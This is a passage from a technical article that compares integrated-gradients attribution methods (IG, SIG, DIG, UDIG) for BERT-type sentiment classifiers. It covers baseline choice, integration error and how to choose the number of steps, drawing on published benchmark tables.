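| Function | How the inputs work | IG scores | SIG scores | SIG total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | both are needed | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | each adds its own part | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
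| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | either is enough | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first row, resetting either input to 0 removes the whole output, so each gets full credit. In the last row, resetting either one changes nothing, so neither gets any. IG's totals are right in all three rows, but its scores are identical, so only SIG's scores show which kind of function produced them.

For two words, the excess of SIG's total over the true change is

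$$F(x_1, x_2) - F(x'_1, x_2) - F(x_1, x'_2) + F(x'_1, x'_2),$$

where $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ are the baseline values. This is the usual measure of interaction. It is positive when the words need each other, negative when they can stand in for each other, and zero when their effects simply add up.

In an invented example, a model gives "not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.10 with "not" masked, 0.30 with "bad" masked and 0.50 with both masked. SIG gives "not" a score of 0.70 and "bad" a score of 0.50, which add up to 1.20, although the phrase's probability is only 0.30 higher than that of the all-MASK text. Each score correctly measures how much the probability drops when that word alone is masked, but the scores can't be read as shares of the prediction.

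*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate that uses a single coalition, since it measures only what a feature adds to the full set of others. In the earlier $x_1x_2$ example, moving the inputs one at a time gave all the credit to whichever moved last, and SIG in effect treats every word as the last to move. The word "sequential" is a little misleading, because SIG never builds the sentence up word by word from an all-MASK text. A path that did would keep completeness, but its scores would depend on the order in which words were added.

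Redundant words are the more worrying case for sentiment classifiers, because reviewers tend to repeat themselves. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful". SIG would give all three adjectives scores near zero, and normalisation would then magnify any small differences between them. If every score is exactly zero, normalisation divides by zero.

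The other words can also reveal a masked word, as with "witty" earlier. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) studied Input Marginalization, which replaces a word with BERT's guesses and averages the outputs. In "a good stepping stone", BERT guesses "stepping" with a probability of 0.98, so the word gets almost no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. SIG gives the classifier a MASK instead of the guessed word, so the problem should be milder.

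Because each word has its own baseline, SIG can also break symmetry between single coordinates of different words. An example is the model $F = (a + c)\,b$, where two words have coordinates $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ and all coordinates go from 0 to 1. Swapping $a$ and $c$ never changes $F$, so they should get the same score. On the first word's path, $b$ rises together with $a$, so $a$ gets a score of $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. On the second word's path, $b$ is already 1, so $c$ gets a score of 1. IG gives both 1/2. This failure matters little when only word scores are used.

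### Cost, and a comparison at equal cost

With the same number of steps, SIG takes $N$ times as much computation as IG. On one Nvidia T4 GPU, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for SST2, but around five days to explain 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, or about three and a half minutes per review.

He therefore also ran SIG with fewer steps and gave IG the same budget. These are the results for BERT on SST2, where sentences average about 25 words. Lower is better for log-odds and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

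| Method | Steps | Gradients per 25-word sentence | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.304 |
| IG | 250 | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 | 0.055 |
| IG | 10 × N | 250 | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.066 |
| SIG | 10 | 250 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 | 4.93 |
| SIG | 50 | 1,250 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 | 4.82 |

SIG with 10 steps beats IG with 250 on all three metrics, so SIG's lead isn't due only to more computation. The extra steps hardly improve IG's scores, which suggests that its integral was already accurate enough and that IG measures something less useful for these tests.

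SIG's score improves from −1.14 with 10 steps to −1.19 with 50. Exact SIG has only one possible ranking per text, so the change must come from integration error that puts some words in the wrong order. Masking has no integration error, so it would probably score about as well as SIG with 50 steps, using roughly a fiftieth of the forward passes.

Delta is the gap between the summed scores and the output's change from an all-MASK text. For IG it measures integration error. For SIG it also includes the interactions between words, which is presumably why it stays near 5 however many steps are used. tint computes the same gap as SIG's convergence error, so a large value doesn't mean that more steps are needed. Comparing each word's total with $F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$ does measure SIG's integration error, but these differences are the exact scores, so computing them makes the integral unnecessary.

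The time saved could be used to find redundant words. A sentence of 25 words has 300 pairs, so masking each word and each pair takes 326 forward passes, including one for the unmasked sentence. That is less work than SIG with 10 steps, since a backward pass usually takes more computation than a forward one. The interaction formula, applied with the other words left in place, then shows which pairs contain words that depend on each other and which contain words that can replace each other.

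For long texts, even $N + 1$ passes may be too many. All of SIG's paths end at the same point, the actual text, so a single gradient there gives a one-step estimate for every word:

$$\nabla_{x_i} F(x)\cdot(x_i - \text{MASK}) .$$

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) used this estimate to choose which amino acids to mask when changing a predicted property of a protein. The resulting change was on average only 5 per cent smaller than with real occlusion, and the calculation was around 100 times faster. But the estimate relies on the gradient at the end point, so it will miss words whose effect has saturated.

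### Do removal metrics favour SIG?

Log-odds and comprehensiveness remove the top 20 per cent of the words and record how the output changes. SIG does the same with one word. In a five-word sentence, 20 per cent is one word, so the measurements are the same. If the test also replaces that word with MASK, as SIG does, no attribution can score better than exact SIG.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to removal tests in general, arguing that such a test is itself an attribution method and so measures how similar two methods are, not how faithful either is. In the paper's experiment with BERT on SST2, leave-one-out by deletion scored 0.541 and Input Marginalization 0.477 when the test deleted words. When the test replaced words with BERT's guesses, Input Marginalization scored higher, at 0.391 against 0.378. A third method, which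 uses PAD to hide words, came last on both tests but first when the test replaced words with PAD. Pham and colleagues found the same reversal between the deletion test and the test using BERT's guesses, both on SST2 and on a dataset of sentence pairs.

SIG probably gets some help of this kind, but it is hard to say how much. Masking five words of a 25-word review together isn't the same as masking each alone, and the results can differ greatly when words are redundant. Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat occlusion on two metrics that remove single words. Yet on their version of comprehensiveness, which averages over removing every share of the text from none to all, occlusion scored 0.509 on a RoBERTa classifier and IG scored 0.525, even though occlusion and the metric both deleted words. LIME, which removes many words at once in random combinations, scored 0.682. An average over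 all shares gives less weight to the first few words than a test that stops at 20 per cent, so occlusion could still have an advantage in Enguehard's setting.

Across Enguehard's nine combinations of model and dataset, SIG had better log-odds with a MASK baseline in five and with a PAD baseline in four, so a match between baseline and filler doesn't fully explain the results either.

Planted cues avoid the circularity because the right answer is known without removing any words. Zhou and Shah randomised the labels of film-review sentences and inserted one telling word into each, such as "terrible" or "excellent". Occlusion ranked the planted word first every time, while IG's precision was 0.82. They then spread the cue over many small replacements, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other, which changed 27 per cent of the words on average. Precision fell to 0.40 for occlusion and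 0.49 for IG, compared with 0.27 for random scores. One would expect this weakness from the last row of the table of functions, where either input is enough, so masking one at a time finds neither.

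## Choosing the number of steps and checking the integral

A program can only add up gradients at a finite number of points, so every computed path attribution contains some numerical error. More points usually reduce the error but take more computing time. Completeness gives a quick way to check whether there are enough points, because the exact scores would add up to a total that takes only two forward passes to compute.

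### Computing Delta

Delta is the gap between the two totals. With $\hat A_i$ for the computed score of coordinate $i$,

$$\Delta = \sum_i \hat A_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big), \qquad \Delta\% = 100\,\frac{|\Delta|}{|F(x) - F(x')|}.$$

If the baseline gets a probability of 0.50, the text gets 0.95 and the scores add up to 0.43, then Delta is −0.02, an error of 4.4 per cent of the 0.45 difference. The sum has to use the raw coordinate scores, not $L_2$ norms or the normalised word scores of UDIG and SIG.

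Enguehard uses the signed gap in output units, while Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, use the percentage. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, returns the gap in output units for each text on request, so the user has to calculate the percentage. Both are worth checking, because a gap of 0.007 hardly matters when the output changed by 0.45 but is 700 per cent of the change when the output changed by 0.001.

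*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for IG, Delta is exactly the numerical error in the total. Individual word scores can still be wrong when Delta is zero, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the total. Suppose $F = x_1 + x_2^3 - x_3^3$, with every input going from 0 to 1. The exact scores are 1, 1 and −1. IG's usual sum with four steps gives 1, 1.41 and −1.41. Both sets add up to 1, so Delta is zero even though two of the three IG scores are 41 per cent too large in magnitude.

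*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, adds a check that can detect this. It computes the attributions with $m$ and $2m$ steps and correlates the two sets of scores. In the example, eight steps give 1.20 instead of 1.41, so the scores are still changing with the number of steps.

### Where to take the gradients

The usual IG formula evaluates the gradient at whichever end of each step is closer to the input. The alternatives are to evaluate it at the end closer to the baseline, evaluate it at the midpoint, or average the gradients at both ends (the trapezoid rule). The function $f(x) = x^3$ shows how much this choice matters. On the path from 0 to 1, $x$ should get a score of 1.

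| Rule | Score with 4 steps | Delta | Score with 8 steps | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline end | 0.656 | 34% | 0.820 | 18% |
| Input end | 1.406 | 41% | 1.195 | 20% |
| Midpoint | 0.984 | 1.6% | 0.996 | 0.4% |
| Trapezoid | 1.031 | 3.1% | 1.008 | 0.8% |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the left and right endpoint rules and quarters that of the midpoint and trapezoid rules. The trapezoid rule needs one more gradient than the midpoint rule, but when the number of steps doubles, it can reuse all the gradients already computed, while the midpoint rule can't reuse any.

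Captum's default is 50 points placed by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points to integrate polynomials exactly up to a high degree. This is usually very accurate on smooth functions, but Makino and colleagues found plain Riemann sums consistently more accurate on BERT and RoBERTa. I am cautious about that result because the Gauss–Legendre formula they print puts the weights inside the model's input instead of multiplying the gradients by them. Their code may well be correct, but the comparison needs repeating.

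### How many steps are enough

Many papers use one number of steps for a whole dataset, often from the range of 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested. Makino and colleagues tested this practice on base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with 100 texts from each of three classification datasets. For each text, they recorded the smallest number of steps that brought Delta within 5 per cent. For BERT-large on news articles, more than 60 of the 100 texts reached this threshold within 100 steps. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, 1,186 of 1,200 cases did so within 1,000 steps.

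The error on the remaining texts can be very large. For BERT-large on news, some Deltas were still above 700 per cent with 5,000 steps. The error also does not fall steadily as the number of steps increases. In one text it was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870.

Makino and colleagues explain this by the shape of the gradient, which is near zero along most of the line and large in a narrow stretch. Suppose a probability stays at 0.50, climbs to 0.95 between $\alpha = 0.14$ and $0.16$, and stays there. Ten evenly spaced steps miss the climb, so the scores add up to 0 and Delta is 100 per cent. Twenty steps hit it once, at 0.15, where the slope is 22.5. That one gradient contributes $22.5/20 = 1.125$, so Delta rises to 150 per cent. Some of the most extreme percentages may instead come from texts whose output is close to the baseline's, but the paper doesn't report the output changes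 separately.

The error can fluctuate as the number of steps changes, so the first value below 5 per cent may be luck. Makino and colleagues recommend doubling the steps for each text until the error settles, which is safer than stopping at the first good value. Small increases are a weaker test, because results can match at two nearby step counts and then change. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a model's internal parts, reports a difference in attribution similarity of 0.10 with both two and three steps, then 0.31 with four and 0.26 with seven.

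Text generators seem to need more steps than most classifiers. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, whose Delta was more erratic. In mixture-of-experts models, where the output can jump, extra steps may not help at all, as the earlier OLMoE figures showed.

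Setting the number of steps separately for each path reduces computation. *XU-RS* (2026) ran IG on a language model's prompt from 128 reference inputs, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting earlier runs and checks, while using 2,048 points for every path would have taken 262,144. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, choose the positions of the points, not just their number, and report up to a fourfold saving in computation.

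### Why more points can hurt DIG

For IG, a larger $m$ puts more points on the same line. For DIG, it produces a different path, because $m$ sets both the number of anchor words and how far the adjustment moves a stray coordinate. Sanyal and Ren measured the effect for DistilBERT on SST2, using the MAXCOUNT search:

| Points | IG Delta | IG log-odds | DIG Delta | DIG log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
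| 10 | 8.1% | −0.984 | 2.3% | −1.252 |
| 30 | 3.4% | −0.950 | 4.9% | −1.259 |
| 100 | 1.2% | −0.933 | 9.8% | −1.258 |
| 300 | 0.7% | −0.940 | 11.0% | −1.242 |

They attribute DIG's rising error to longer paths, which are harder to integrate. The large final jump described earlier probably contributes too. In that example, the jump covers $(1 - 1/m)^{m-2}$ of the distance. This fraction never falls below $1/e$, about 37 per cent, so adding anchors can't make the jump small.

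Sanyal and Ren's remedy is up-sampling, which keeps the anchors and inserts the midpoint of every segment. Each round nearly doubles the number of gradients:

| Rounds of up-sampling | Points | Delta | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4.9% | −1.259 |
| 1 | 59 | 3.7% | −1.229 |
| 2 | 117 | 2.8% | −1.184 |
| 3 | 233 | 1.9% | −1.181 |

As points are inserted, the error falls but log-odds get slightly worse. Sanyal and Ren doubt that the two are causally related. But the inserted points lie on the existing segments, so all four rows approximate the same integral and differ only in numerical accuracy. Some of DIG's good score must therefore come from its coarse approximation. DIG leads IG by 0.31 when each has 30 points, and by 0.24 when DIG has 233 and IG has 300, so most of the lead remains, at least on this model and dataset.

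The length of the neighbour list also changes the path. With 30 points and no up-sampling, Delta was 21.4 per cent for lists of 10 words, 12.2 for 30, 14.2 for 100, 10.6 for 200, 8.5 for 300 and 4.9 for 500. A longer list probably offers anchors that need less adjustment. But the 100-word list gave the best log-odds, and its Delta was nearly three times the 5 per cent threshold that Sanyal and Ren used to choose their settings.

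### Conflicting Deltas for DIG

Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median error (Delta) of 33.0 per cent for DIG with DistilBERT on SST2, while Sanyal and Ren report 3.7 per cent. The calculations appear to be the same, since both used one round of up-sampling and produced log-odds of −1.229.

Taking a median instead of a mean can't explain this by itself. If half the texts have an absolute error of at least 33 per cent, the mean absolute error is at least 16.5 per cent. The two papers must have measured different quantities or computed them differently, and neither gives a formula for its percentage. The README of Sanyal and Ren's code gives the commands for running DIG but doesn't define Delta either. The DIG function in tint returns a gap in output units for each text, so the user has to decide how to convert the gaps to percentages and average them.

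The two papers' figures may differ because one is a mean of signed errors and the other a median of absolute errors. If half the texts had an error of +36.7 per cent and the other half −29.3, the signed mean would be 3.7 and the median absolute error 33.0, which matches both papers. The denominator could also explain the difference. If a baseline already favours one class, the output changes little for texts of that class, so their individual percentage errors can be huge, while dividing the average error by the average change would give a modest figure. Both explanations are guesses. Computing several versions of Delta from one set of DIG scores would show whether either is right.

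Until someone does that, the 5 per cent threshold from one paper can't be applied to the other. By Sinha Roy and Kundu's measure, UDIG's medians range from 15 to 31 per cent, all above the threshold, although they are always lower than DIG's. The comparison with DIG also mixes two effects, because UDIG starts from MASK and DIG from PAD, so the percentages have different denominators.

### What a small Delta leaves open

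Completeness holds for every baseline and path, so a small Delta is evidence only that the program computed the integral well. In the results above, IG's log-odds worsened slightly, from −0.984 to −0.940, as its Delta fell from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent. DIG had better log-odds than IG at every number of points, including those where its Delta was many times larger.

Once the error is low, trying another baseline is a better use of computing time than adding steps, because it is likely to change the explanation more.

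For SIG, a large Delta against an all-MASK text doesn't even indicate a bad integral. In the $x_1x_2$ example, SIG's exact scores are 1 and 1, but the output changes by only 1, so Delta is 1 without any numerical error. The gap comes from the interaction between the words. The right check compares each word's total with the effect of masking that word alone:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_j \widehat{\mathrm{SIG}}_{ij} - \big(F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})\big).$$

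The largest $|\Delta_i|$ is more informative than the sum because errors can cancel in the sum. Anyone who needs only word scores can use the masking differences instead of computing the integral.

### Setting the number of steps

1. Run the model on the baseline and the text, with the same $F$ as in the attribution. If the outputs are nearly equal, judge Delta in output units, or reconsider the baseline.

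2. For IG, start with about 32 steps and the trapezoid rule. Compute Delta from the raw scores before any normalisation.

3. Double the steps until Delta is below 5 per cent at two successive settings and the highest-ranked words stay the same. Keep the gradients from earlier rounds, so that each doubling only pays for the new points.

4. For DIG and UDIG, fix the number of anchors and the length of the neighbour list first, then up-sample. Raising $m$ instead changes the explanation being computed. For SIG, use the check for each word.

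5. If a text hasn't settled by about 1,000 steps, compare the output change over each segment of the path with the scores added there. Completeness holds for every segment, so the largest gaps show where to put more points. A gap that persists however short the segment becomes suggests a jump in the output.

6. Report the formula for Delta, its median over the texts and the number of texts above the threshold. A mean on its own can hide the few explanations that failed.

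## Comparing paths in BERT-type classifiers with the baseline held fixed

Sanyal and Ren (DIG), Enguehard (SIG), and Sinha Roy and Kundu (UDIG) tested their methods on the same three collections of English film reviews, using fine-tuned models from the same public library. Enguehard also followed Sanyal and Ren's test design and ran each method twice, once with PAD as the baseline and once with MASK. These results let us compare paths that share a baseline.

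The table gives log-odds after replacing the top 20 per cent of words, so lower is better. The IG, DIG and SIG scores are Enguehard's, with Sanyal and Ren's scores in brackets. The DIG scores in both columns use the GREEDY search. The UDIG scores come from Sinha Roy and Kundu, who didn't test RoBERTa.

| Dataset and model | IG, PAD | DIG, PAD | SIG, PAD | IG, MASK | DIG, MASK | SIG, MASK | UDIG, MASK |
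|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.95 (−0.95) | −1.22 (−1.22) | −1.99 | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 | −1.65 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.73 (−0.74) | −0.81 (−0.76) | −1.35 | −1.44 | −0.82 | −1.62 | – |
| SST2, BERT | −0.66 (−0.67) | −0.88 (−0.88) | −1.30 | −0.98 | −0.78 | −1.19 | −1.02 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.47 (−0.45) | −0.81 (−0.88) | −2.16 | −1.50 | −0.78 | −1.95 | −0.97 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.50 (−0.73) | −0.63 (−0.68) | −0.86 | −1.35 | −0.66 | −1.37 | – |
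| IMDB, BERT | −0.58 (−0.64) | −0.97 (−1.15) | −1.96 | −1.58 | −1.06 | −2.12 | −1.08 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.42 (−0.42) | −0.50 (−0.50) | −0.75 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.36 (−0.37) | −0.35 (−0.39) | −0.77 | −0.79 | −0.43 | −0.87 | – |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.80 (−0.79) | −1.06 (−1.06) | −1.55 | −1.19 | −1.05 | −1.52 | −1.07 |

The two sets of PAD scores agree well for DistilBERT and BERT on SST2 and Rotten Tomatoes, where DIG's results match on all three metrics. They agree less well for RoBERTa and on IMDB. In each paper, DIG beats IG in eight of nine settings. The exception is RoBERTa on IMDB in Sanyal and Ren, and RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes in Enguehard.

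### The better path depends on the baseline

DIG loses its advantage over IG when both methods use MASK as the baseline, and IG then has better log-odds in all nine settings. For DistilBERT on SST2, replacing IG's straight path with DIG's improves log-odds by 0.27 when the baseline is PAD but worsens it by 0.27 when the baseline is MASK.

Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, shows the same reversal. The IG, DIG and SIG scores are again Enguehard's.

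| Dataset and model | IG, PAD | DIG, PAD | SIG, PAD | IG, MASK | DIG, MASK | SIG, MASK | UDIG, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 | 0.389 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 | – |
| SST2, BERT | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 | 0.293 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.297 | 0.585 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
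| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.187 | 0.291 | 0.441 | 0.186 | 0.404 | – |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 | 0.191 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.318 | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.361 | – |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 | 0.280 |
| Mean of the nine | 0.194 | 0.245 | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.269 | 0.413 | – |

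DIG outperforms IG in all nine settings when both start from PAD, but IG outperforms DIG in all nine when both start from MASK. The ranking by sufficiency is the same in eight of the nine settings for each baseline. Switching from PAD to MASK hardly changed DIG's results but doubled IG's average comprehensiveness. In these experiments, IG's weak results from PAD seem to be due more to the baseline than to the straight-line path.

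Enguehard thinks this undermines Sanyal and Ren's idea that the discreteness of the vocabulary matters much for explanations. That seems mostly right. A straight line to MASK also passes through points that match no word, so if those points were the main problem, changing the baseline shouldn't have fixed it. But neither paper measured how close DIG's points come to real words when the path ends at MASK, and Enguehard kept the 30 points that Sanyal and Ren had chosen for PAD. DIG might do better with settings chosen for MASK, though it was far behind on IMDB.

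DIG may depend less on the baseline than IG does because its lists of candidate anchors are the same for every baseline. Every point before the input on IG's line is a blend of the input and the baseline.

### How much SIG adds

With a PAD baseline, SIG, which moves one word at a time, has twice IG's average comprehensiveness. With a MASK baseline, the averages are 0.413 for SIG and 0.386 for IG. Most of SIG's lead therefore disappears when the user switches IG's baseline from PAD to MASK, which requires no extra computation.

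With MASK as the baseline, SIG's lead in comprehensiveness is mainly on BERT, where it averages 0.064, compared with 0.016 on DistilBERT and 0.002 on RoBERTa. IG has the better comprehensiveness in two of the nine settings. SIG has the better log-odds in eight settings and the better sufficiency in eight, so it is the strongest method in these tables overall, but by a smaller margin than in the PAD columns. Plain masking can replace exact SIG, so the compute required isn't a reason to ignore the lead on BERT.

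Enguehard also describes SIG as robust to the choice between PAD and MASK. SIG is far more stable than IG, with an average change in log-odds of 0.18 compared with 0.65. But DIG's log-odds changed by only 0.09 on average, and by less than SIG's in eight of the nine settings. The largest change for SIG was on RoBERTa with IMDB, where log-odds went from −0.86 to −1.37 and comprehensiveness from 0.291 to 0.404, so SIG users still have to choose a baseline. Stability alone is also a weak reason to choose a method, since DIG is the most stable of the three but performs worst with the MASK baseline.

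### UDIG changed the path and the baseline together

Sinha Roy and Kundu compare UDIG from MASK with DIG from PAD. Their IG scores on SST2 are identical to Sanyal and Ren's PAD scores, so IG evidently started from PAD too. They write that MASK gave UDIG better scores, but they don't print results for UDIG from PAD, so their tables can't separate the effect of the evenly spaced anchors from that of the new baseline.

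Enguehard's results suggest that changing the baseline is enough to produce a gain as large as UDIG's. For DistilBERT on SST2, UDIG's comprehensiveness is 0.141 higher than IG's in Sinha Roy and Kundu's comparison. In Enguehard's tables, switching plain IG from a PAD baseline to a MASK baseline raises comprehensiveness by 0.194. The two papers share six settings. IG with a MASK baseline beats UDIG on comprehensiveness in all six, on log-odds in five and on sufficiency in four.

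Some of IG's wins over UDIG are too small to trust when the scores come from different papers. All three papers report IG scores from PAD, and for DistilBERT and BERT these differ by up to 0.05 in comprehensiveness. IG's lead over UDIG ranges from 0.027 to 0.169, and only the two IMDB gaps are well above that variation. The IMDB samples also differ most, with about 650 reviews for UDIG and 2,000 for Enguehard. The results therefore show no advantage for UDIG over IG from the same baseline, but they don't establish that UDIG is worse.

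The other useful comparison is between UDIG and DIG from MASK, because they differ mainly in where the anchors lie. UDIG's comprehensiveness is higher in three settings, lower in two and tied in one. Its log-odds are better in five of the six, mostly by small amounts. Any benefit from even spacing is therefore modest.

### The Gradient × Input anomaly

Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient at the actual text by the text's embedding. It has no baseline and no path, so its scores should be the same in Enguehard's PAD tables and MASK tables. They aren't:

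| Dataset and model | Log-odds, PAD → MASK table | Comprehensiveness, PAD → MASK table | Sufficiency, PAD → MASK table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.402 → −0.412 | 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.375 → 0.375 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.318 → −0.199 | 0.085 → 0.076 | 0.398 → 0.426 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.454 → −0.263 | 0.092 → 0.092 | 0.439 → 0.439 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.189 → −0.153 | 0.082 → 0.077 | 0.209 → 0.209 |
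| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.216 → −0.089 | 0.047 → 0.043 | 0.315 → 0.300 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.654 → −0.291 | 0.087 → 0.089 | 0.299 → 0.298 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.152 → −0.257 | 0.068 → 0.068 | 0.315 → 0.315 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.211 → −0.121 | 0.062 → 0.062 | 0.363 → 0.363 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.806 → −0.438 | 0.143 → 0.143 | 0.438 → 0.438 |

Log-odds changed in every row, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed the same in five rows. A different sample of texts or a different model would normally change all three metrics, so something specific to log-odds must have changed.

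The filler is the likely cause, because only log-odds uses one in Sanyal and Ren's tests. If Enguehard's code also uses the baseline token as the filler, then changing PAD to MASK would change log-odds but not the other two metrics. This is an inference from the numbers. The project page of tint, *time interpret*, lists the SIG experiments in its language section, so anyone with the code could test the idea by running Gradient × Input twice on the same texts and changing only the baseline setting.

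The filler can't explain all the changes. The small ones on IMDB could come from drawing a new random sample of reviews. RoBERTa's changes on SST2 are harder to explain, because all three metrics changed even though the test set is fixed. RoBERTa's PAD scores match Sanyal and Ren's exactly, which suggests that something else differed in the MASK run, perhaps the model or the way the code handled its tokens.

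The anomaly means that the PAD and MASK columns for log-odds are probably on different scales, so IG's change from −0.95 to −1.96 on DistilBERT shouldn't be read as the effect of switching to the MASK baseline. Comprehensiveness is safer for comparing the baselines. In the five rows where Gradient × Input kept the same score, IG's comprehensiveness rose by 0.106 to 0.203 from PAD to MASK, and a change in the test is very unlikely to have caused that.

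Comparing IG with DIG inside the MASK columns is even safer, since both methods were scored on the same test. But a different filler might change the methods' ranking as well as their scores. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that rankings of attribution methods for text generators were consistent when a second model wrote fluent replacement text, but differed significantly with other kinds of replacement.

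### An independent test, and what the nine settings cover

Aghababaei and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent check of SIG, which they ran on their RoBERTa model of agency. They left out DIG because it was computationally demanding and had shown no consistent gain over IG on RoBERTa. With a zero baseline for both methods, SIG did not improve on IG, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to about 10 tokens. SIG took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for IG.

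This is an imperfect test of Enguehard's recommendation, since SIG started from zero and used only 50 steps on the longer texts, compared with IG's 300. Still, the result agrees with Enguehard's RoBERTa scores, where SIG's average lead in comprehensiveness nearly disappeared once IG had a good baseline. The exception for short texts also makes sense, because removing 20 per cent of so few tokens is close to what SIG measures.

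The two papers' results for MASK differ. In Enguehard's RoBERTa classifiers, IG from MASK scored 1.8 to 2.6 times as high on comprehensiveness as IG from PAD, but in the agency model MASK was the worst baseline by a small margin. All of these models are RoBERTa, so architecture alone doesn't determine which baseline works.

The nine settings also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because some of the datasets and models are related. SST2 takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection, and DistilBERT is a compressed BERT. Each setting uses one trained model, and *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns that models with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different faithfulness scores when training starts from different random weights. A reversal in all nine rows is unlikely to be noise, but a gap of 0.01 in one row could easily change sign if the model were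 retrained. The papers give no confidence intervals for these scores.

All the scores in the two large tables also come from classifying English text as positive or negative, with a fifth of the words removed. IG's rank can change a lot with the task. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) masked the words that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. For an LSTM with attention, IG was the worst method on IMDB and among the best on bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks. The order of IG, DIG and SIG on film reviews may therefore not carry over to other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

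### An experiment that would separate the three choices

The experiment would cross every path with every baseline and every filler, on the same texts and models. A reasonable version would use IG, DIG, UDIG and one-word masking as the paths, PAD, MASK and zero vectors as the baselines, and PAD, MASK, zero vectors and deletion as the ways of removing words. That gives 12 attributions per text and 48 combinations to score. The 48 combinations take less compute than one might expect, because each attribution can be reused for every filler and scoring needs only forward passes. DistilBERT on SST2 would be a good starting point, since Sanyal and Ren released the commands for it.

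The results would then answer questions that the published tables leave open:

- If IG from MASK beats IG from PAD even when the filler is PAD, its gain doesn't depend on matching the test.
- If UDIG beats DIG from the same baseline, the even spacing deserves some credit.
- If DIG beats IG from PAD and loses from MASK with every filler, the reversal is a real interaction between path and baseline.

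The experiment should include Gradient × Input as a control. Its score may change with the filler, but if it changes with the baseline, the experiment contains a mistake. Training each model several times would show which differences are larger than the variation between runs.

A second part could avoid fillers by planting words that determine the label, as Bastings and colleagues did. Besides precision, they measured how far down the ranking a user must go to find all the planted tokens, which helps to tell a near miss from a complete failure. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, but this comparison should plant existing words, which have the kind of neighbours DIG and UDIG were designed for. A new token's embedding may have no sensible neighbours, which could put both methods at a disadvantage unrelated to how they perform on ordinary text. Bastings and colleagues note that existing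 words also work as long as no example in the data contradicts the planted rule.

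## Baselines and paths for models that generate text

Enguehard's best IG results came from a MASK baseline, but most text generators have no MASK token. These models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. The earlier tokens are always present during training, so the models aren't trained to predict from text with gaps.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that every common way of representing an absent token (zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks) lies outside a standard model's training data, so the model's output partly reflects how it extrapolates.

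### What people use instead

Zero vectors are a common baseline. Liu and colleagues start IG from them, as do Ghasemi Madani and colleagues. The PAD token is another option, though its embedding may be nearly untrained, as with BERT. The end-of-text token is trained, but it has its own meaning, since unrelated text often follows it.

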